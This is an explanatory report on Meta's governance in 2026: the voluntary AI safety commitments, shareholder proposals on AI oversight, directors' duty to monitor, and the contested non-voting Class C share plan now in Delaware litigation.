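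The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 the White House urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). In September Zuckerberg argued that competition and legal liability already gave each company enough reason to build safely (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). Two weeks later Meta and five other companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes as a plan for independent audits and strong internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

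On 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to adopt standards for their controls and set up independent committees to review the companies' compliance by 31 January 2027, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies and the government have not yet fully defined which "key areas" the controls must cover.

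These committees will probably consist of directors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) calls the January step "board reviews". Zuckerberg said in September that the companies had agreed on who would read the auditors' reports, and *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (B.T., 2026) translates his words with a Danish term for senior management that probably stands for "boards". The accord is not legally binding, so it creates no duty for directors. But if Meta keeps its word, its directors will receive outside findings about its models and could not easily claim later that nobody had warned them.

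### Three shareholder proposals

Shareholders put three related proposals on the ballot in May 2026. The first asked for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI. The second asked for a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of privacy risks, for Meta's generative AI chatbots. The third asked for a report on tying executives' pay to improvements in child safety.

The board opposed all three. It called the report on AI data unnecessary because Meta already reviews the risks, explains its practices in its privacy policy and other disclosures, and consults people inside and outside the company. It also cited oversight by the audit & privacy committee, without telling shareholders what the committee had found or changed.

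Meta reported the votes in the table. The last column again assumes that Zuckerberg cast all of his votes against, and both percentages exclude abstentions.

| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support, all votes | Estimated support, other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data | 504 | 4,447 | 10% | 33% |
| Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 7% | 21% |
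| Report on child safety in executive pay | 169 | 4,777 | 3% | 11% |

On these estimates, all three proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. Outside shareholders were evidently willing to oppose the board, since they strongly supported one vote per share at the same meeting. Their reasons cannot be determined from the vote totals, but some may have thought the requested reports duplicated existing ones or disliked the wording. The proposal for a report on AI data still received considerable support, with a third of the outside vote.

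### The duty to monitor and the privacy suit

Delaware directors must watch for serious risks as part of their duty of loyalty. This obligation goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision, and carelessness alone does not breach it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak.

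The privacy suit against Meta's directors was based on an alleged failure to obey the law. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an order on how the company, then called Facebook, handled users' data. The commission announced in March 2018 that it was investigating whether Facebook had complied, and in June 2019 the board approved a settlement that included a $5 billion payment. The shareholders, led by two pension funds and a union fund, accused directors and officers of breaching their duties by allowing the violations. They also accused Zuckerberg of trading shares on inside information. Alford and Andreessen, who are still directors, were among the defendants.

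In May 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claims for breach of duty. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, after four failed mediations, and the two sides reached a deal the next morning. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), the defendants' insurers were to pay the $190 million to Meta. The plaintiffs' legal costs would be deducted from this, and their lawyers could seek fees of up to 30%. The defendants denied all wrongdoing.

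Meta also agreed to adopt a set of governance measures within 90 business days of the settlement taking effect. It acknowledged that the suit had been a significant factor in its decision to appoint several new independent directors since April 2018. Even a lawsuit that ends without a verdict can therefore influence a board that outside shareholders cannot vote out.

The settlement decided nothing about the directors' duties, so it sets no precedent for AI. The court's 2023 ruling took the shareholders' allegations as true and held only that the case could go on. A case about AI would also differ on the facts, because Facebook's directors were dealing with a government order addressed to their own company, and no comparable order governs the release of Meta's model weights.

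The parallel is closer for AI data because Meta agreed to a second privacy order in 2019, with restrictions lasting twenty years. Directors who knew that AI training was violating that order would face much the same accusation as before. A suit over an open model would probably need evidence that the directors knew of a breach of a law such as SB 53, or ignored repeated warnings of serious danger. One botched test by a contractor would be weak evidence of that, but the evidence would be much stronger if an auditor reported the fault and the board did not respond.

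## The 2026 negotiation over non-voting shares

On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a plan to issue non-voting Class C shares. The shares would let the company raise money for AI, and let Zuckerberg sell part of his stake, without reducing his control. Because he stood to gain personally, a special committee of three independent directors negotiated the terms with him. Shareholders have since sued to stop the plan, and Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before the court rules.

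### Why Meta wanted shares without votes

Meta concluded in late 2025 that it would need outside capital for AI. In May 2026, management showed the board forecasts in which the company would raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Selling Class A shares on that scale would dilute Zuckerberg's vote, and he told the special committee that he would not support a large share sale that did so. A board can normally sell shares already authorised by the charter without shareholder approval, so his objection mattered mainly because he can replace the directors.

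Meta had also stopped the share buybacks that used to protect Zuckerberg's voting power. It spent $26.3 billion on them in 2025 but has bought back no shares for four quarters, Gerut reports, because it wants the cash for AI. Employees received $21 billion in share-based pay in the first nine months of 2026, and without buybacks those awards also dilute his voting power.

Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority was in no immediate danger. Meta estimated in its filing that it could raise about $700 billion in equity before he lost it. That estimate fits the vote count. He would keep his majority until Meta had issued about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, which would raise just under $700 billion at $580.60 each, the reference price in the final agreement.

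California's proposed wealth tax, Proposition 40, could reduce that margin. Gioino puts Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion. Most of his wealth is in Meta shares, so he would probably have to sell some to pay it. Selling enough to cover the tax could cut his voting power to about 53%, according to the filing as reported by Dina (2026) in *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*.

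Those two figures are inconsistent. At $580.60 a share, selling $12 billion of Class B stock would leave Zuckerberg with about 59% of the votes. To fall to 53%, he would have to sell about 82 million shares, worth about $47 billion, so the filing must assume a much larger tax bill or include other sales and dilution. The tax and the fundraising were each manageable alone, but together they could have ended his majority control. If he did fall to 53%, Meta could sell only about $170 billion of new Class A shares before he lost his majority.

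Californians voted on the tax on 3 November, two weeks after the board approved the share plan, which does not depend on the result.

### From the first request to the agreement

The special committee consisted of Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu. It met 33 times over eight months, so it had started work well before 8 July, when Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the tax could force him to sell shares. This supports Meta's statement that his tax bill was only one of several reasons for the plan.

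Zuckerberg also reminded Kimmitt that he had taken a salary of $1 a year since 2013. On 3 August his lawyers asked for a pay package like those that other founders had recently received. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that he asked that month for 20 non-voting Class C shares for every existing share. Because 20 of every 21 shares would have carried no vote, he could eventually have sold about 95% of his economic stake and kept all his votes.

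The committee called the request "excessive". It offered a Class C dividend just large enough for Zuckerberg to cover the tax, payable only if voters approved the tax.

Meta describes the talks as "protracted and, at several points, contentious". At one stage the committee's members discussed resigning if they could not reach a settlement. Their resignations would have embarrassed Meta and also hurt Zuckerberg, because approval by an independent committee protects such a deal in court.

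At a board dinner on 9 September, Zuckerberg said he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale on 13 September. He warned the committee that employees would notice. The two sides agreed terms on 14 September. The dates suggest that the prospect of his leaving hurried the committee, though the negotiators had been exchanging offers for weeks and may already have been close to a deal.

The committee recommended the plan unanimously, and the board approved it on 19 October. Zuckerberg's holding companies consented in writing the next day. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to the other shareholders, explains that no further approval was needed.

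### What Zuckerberg can sell, and when

Every shareholder is to receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share. This works like a two-for-one stock split, except that the new shares have no votes. Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his Class C shares at once. If he holds N shares before the dividend, he holds 2N afterwards, and the part he may sell is

0.2N / 2N = 10% of his economic stake.

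The calculation treats a Class C share as worth the same as a Class A share. If Class C shares trade slightly lower, as non-voting shares often do, the part he can sell is worth a little less than 10%.

Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that two rules apply to the other 80% under the Founder Alignment Agreement, a contract between Meta and Zuckerberg. He can sell these shares only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares, and they become free at 2.5% a quarter while he stays in charge. Press accounts differ, with Gerut describing the first rule and Dina the second.

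The agreement calls the restricted shares "stapled". For each one he sells, he must either sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into a Class A share no later than two business days after the sale settles. This preserves the old trade-off between raising money and keeping votes, because the dividend in effect splits each of his Class B shares into a voting half and a non-voting half. Selling both halves raises about as much money and gives up as many votes as selling the original share would have.

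At the end of each full calendar quarter in which Zuckerberg works full-time as an executive or executive chair, the restriction lifts on 2.5% of all the Class C shares he received in the dividend. Releasing the whole 80% takes 32 quarters, or eight years. If he stops working full-time in either role, the schedule pauses, but he forfeits nothing.

Meta says in the filing that he generally cannot cash in "a significant majority" of his Class C shares without losing votes. That is true at first, but the restriction ends for half of them after three years and for all of them after eight. The table shows how far his ownership could fall while he keeps his current votes, if neither he nor Meta sells or issues any other shares.

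| Situation | Zuckerberg's share of the equity | His share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dividend | 13.4% | 60.6% |
| After selling the 20% that is free at once | 12.1% | 60.6% |
| After eight years, with all his Class C shares sold | 6.7% | 60.6% |
| Under the August request, with all his Class C shares sold | 0.6% | 60.6% |

The committee therefore obtained much better terms than Zuckerberg first proposed. It also accepted that he could sell half his stake without giving up any votes, which he cannot do under the present structure.

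In return, Zuckerberg must live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company. The only exception is for "material unforeseen circumstances".

Shareholders will receive another Class C dividend each time the share price doubles from $580.60, provided that their returns average at least 10% a year. These dividends could loosen the stapling rule, because if Zuckerberg comes to hold more stapled shares than voting shares, he must give up proportionally fewer voting shares for each stapled share he sells. For example, if he held twice as many stapled shares as voting shares, he would give up one voting share for every two stapled shares he sold.

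### The company's case

Meta wants shares it can sell to investors, award to employees and use for acquisitions without diluting anyone's vote. The one-for-one dividend is meant to create a large market in Class C shares from the start, so they trade close to the Class A price. The committee also wanted to raise money before competitors did. It said AI fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had already made capital harder to find, although it acknowledged that Meta had enough for its current needs.

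Meta also argues that the plan saves it from having to pay Zuckerberg. The board has long considered his shareholding incentive enough and given him no stock awards. Meta says that with the tax, he "would effectively be paying to serve" as chief executive. The savings could be large, given what other companies have awarded their founders. But the tax would be on his wealth, not his work for Meta, and the other shareholders have no obvious reason to help him keep his votes while he pays it.

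The urgency is also open to question, because Meta can raise a great deal of money without Class C shares. In late October Meta launched a sale of $22.5 billion of Class A shares, to be delivered later under forward contracts, together with preferred shares that convert into common stock. 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026) puts the total equity financing Meta announced that month at $97.5 billion. Even if Meta raised all of it by selling Class A shares at about $600 each, Zuckerberg would still have about 59% of the votes. The case for Class C is stronger over the several years that the May forecasts cover, because repeated sales of that size would further reduce his share of the votes.

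### The shareholders' case

On 27 October, two funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the other directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery on behalf of the Class A shareholders. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder, and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms.

The plaintiffs estimate that he could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of Class C shares. That is almost twice Gioino's estimate of the tax bill, though he would also owe tax on the gains from the sale. Meta's share price has since fallen. 中财网's *Meta无投票权股息计划突遭暂停 诉讼或拖累AI资本运作* (2026) gives a price of about $573 for the start of December, which would value the same shares at about $19.5 billion.

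Opponents of the non-voting Class C shares object partly because public shareholders will never gain votes they might otherwise have gained. Selling Class A or Class B shares shifts some voting power to other owners, but Class C shares let Zuckerberg and Meta raise money without that shift. Meta can correctly reply that no existing shareholder loses a vote, but the shares make Zuckerberg's control less likely to fade over time, which is a loss to any shareholder who hoped it would.

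The plaintiffs also say that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax applies to people who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so moving in September would not have exempted him. His departure could still have harmed Meta by unsettling its staff, and the directors may reasonably have wanted to prevent that, but this would have been a poor reason to help him with a tax he would owe either way.

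The suit also disputes the independence of all three committee members. The published evidence mostly concerns Xu. He disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg and said it would not affect his judgement. According to the complaint, he has also given at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. Xu had publicly taken Zuckerberg's side on the tax that prompted the summer's bargaining, though opposing it does not necessarily mean he wanted Meta's shareholders to soften its effects.

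### What the court has to decide

Until 2025, a controlling shareholder who wanted Delaware judges to defer to a deal like this needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the outside shareholders. Without both, a judge would examine whether the deal's process and price were fair. In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporation law so that either approval is enough, except in deals that take a company private.

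Meta used a committee rather than a vote of the outside shareholders, which would have been risky because about 85% of their votes seem to have supported one vote per share in May. Under the amended law, the board must find the committee's members disinterested and give them the power to negotiate the deal and to reject it. The members must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence.

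The law favours Meta on independence. It presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found him independent of the company and its controlling shareholder under the stock exchange's rules. The plaintiffs need substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. The law also counts the votes of the disinterested members, so the committee's approval might survive a finding against Xu if Kimmitt and Songhurst are disinterested.

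Meta could argue that Zuckerberg had no special interest, because every shareholder receives the same dividend. The Court of Chancery rejected a similar argument in 2017 in a case about NRG Yield, a power company whose parent wanted to keep control while the company issued more shares. The judge reasoned that only the controlling shareholder had control to preserve. He still dismissed the suit, because an independent committee and the outside shareholders had approved the plan.

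If Meta's committee fails the test, the company can still win by proving that the deal was fair. Its best evidence would be the difference between the August request and the final terms. The plaintiffs would cite the threats and argue that the public shareholders received no real governance protection in exchange.

### Facebook in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2026

Zuckerberg also tried to introduce non-voting shares in April 2016, when Facebook proposed giving shareholders two Class C shares for each share they owned. The plan was meant to let him donate most of his wealth to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and keep control of the company. A three-member committee that included Marc Andreessen negotiated the terms, and shareholders approved them that June with the help of Zuckerberg's own votes.

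Investors sued, and their lawyers obtained text messages in which Andreessen advised Zuckerberg, during the negotiation, on how to handle the other committee members. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the court never ruled on it. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen enough that he could fund his philanthropy for at least twenty years without the plan.

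Meta's position is stronger than in the earlier case because it has a documented need for capital, Andreessen was not on the committee, and the law now requires less. But the earlier case shows how much can depend on private messages, which only come out once a lawsuit is under way. The plaintiffs will now have the chance to compare Meta's own account of the 2026 talks with the directors' messages and testimony.

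A more recent case is less encouraging for Meta. In 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a share restructuring at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, designed to preserve its founders' control. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* calls the Meta dispute similar and reports that the court has allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal. The injunction shows that judges will still block such plans under the amended law, but a higher court may reverse it, and Meta's case will depend on the work of Meta's own committee.

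### The timetable

In early November the court scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily. It refused Meta's request for a full trial before 19 January 2027, when the new charter takes effect, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*.

Later that month Meta agreed not to issue any Class C shares while the litigation continues. The court has combined ten shareholder suits into one case, with a trial in April 2027 (Scott, 2026). The agreement removed the main reason for the January hearing, since there will be no new shares to block before the trial.

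*Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the charter's effective date still stands. The new class will therefore exist on 19 January, but nobody will own any of its shares. The Founder Alignment Agreement had required Meta to pay the dividend within five business days of that date, so Zuckerberg waived the deadline. His eight-year release schedule starts with the first full quarter after the dividend, so the delay also postpones the date when he can freely sell all his Class C shares.
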